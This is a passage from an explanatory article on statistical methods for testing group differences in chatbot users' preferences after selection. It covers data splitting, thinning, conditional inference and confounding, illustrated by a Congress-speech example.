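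Conditional inference uses all the data twice and corrects for the selection mathematically, as Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey do for the option with the largest estimate. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* points out that researchers must fully specify in advance how the data determine the selection, and *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) notes that each selection procedure needs its own derivation. Nobody could derive a correction for a language model that reads two batches of explanations and labels the difference "remarkable". Conditional inference would suit a developer who counts preferences for a fixed list of features and keeps the largest gaps.

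*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) compares these approaches and notes that splitting works without modification when the amount of noise in the data is unknown, whereas the theoretical guarantees for thinning and conditional inference require it to be known. Splitting does need independent observations, so the developer has to keep each user's conversations in the same part of the split.

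A developer could also avoid choosing features because the groups differ on them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) tests a very large set of machine-generated hypotheses with statistical methods designed for testing many at once. For preference profiles, this would mean defining several hundred features without looking at group labels, testing all of them and publishing every result. Features with no gap between groups would then appear beside those with large gaps.

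### What held-out data cannot reveal

Measuring a gap on new users removes the part due to luck, but any error that affects both halves equally will replicate. The earlier 15-point gap, which fell to 10.2 points in a large new sample, has a replication ratio of 0.68. Only half of the original gap was a real difference in preference, so the ratio makes the profile look better than it is.

Technical depth, which had one of the highest ratios in the running example, could be an error of this kind. If the classifier labels people as experts partly because they ask for depth, it will create the same gap in both halves, and only labels from another source, such as a quiz, would reveal the error. A judge who thinks novices like analogies will also find the same false gap in any number of new conversations. To detect that error, the developer needs a second judge with different assumptions or the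 users' own ratings.

The entry on everyday analogies replicates in new users because the difference between the groups is real. It misleads only readers who take it as a description of the typical novice, and no test of the difference can detect that error.

In a dataset of speeches in Congress, for example, HypotheSAEs found that speeches containing "I ask unanimous consent", a request to skip the usual procedure, were 30 percentage points more likely to come from Republicans. The difference was significant on held-out speeches. But Sengupta and colleagues found that the majority party uses the phrase most, because its members run the daily business. In their version of the dataset, 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. After they controlled for session, the phrase no longer predicted party, and in sessions with a Democratic majority, speeches containing it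 were more likely to come from Democrats.

A random split could not have exposed this, because both halves had the same 95%. A chatbot developer can guard against it by also testing the profile on users from another period or another product. If novices complained about missing detail mainly because last year's model gave terse answers, the gap may well disappear when the model changes.
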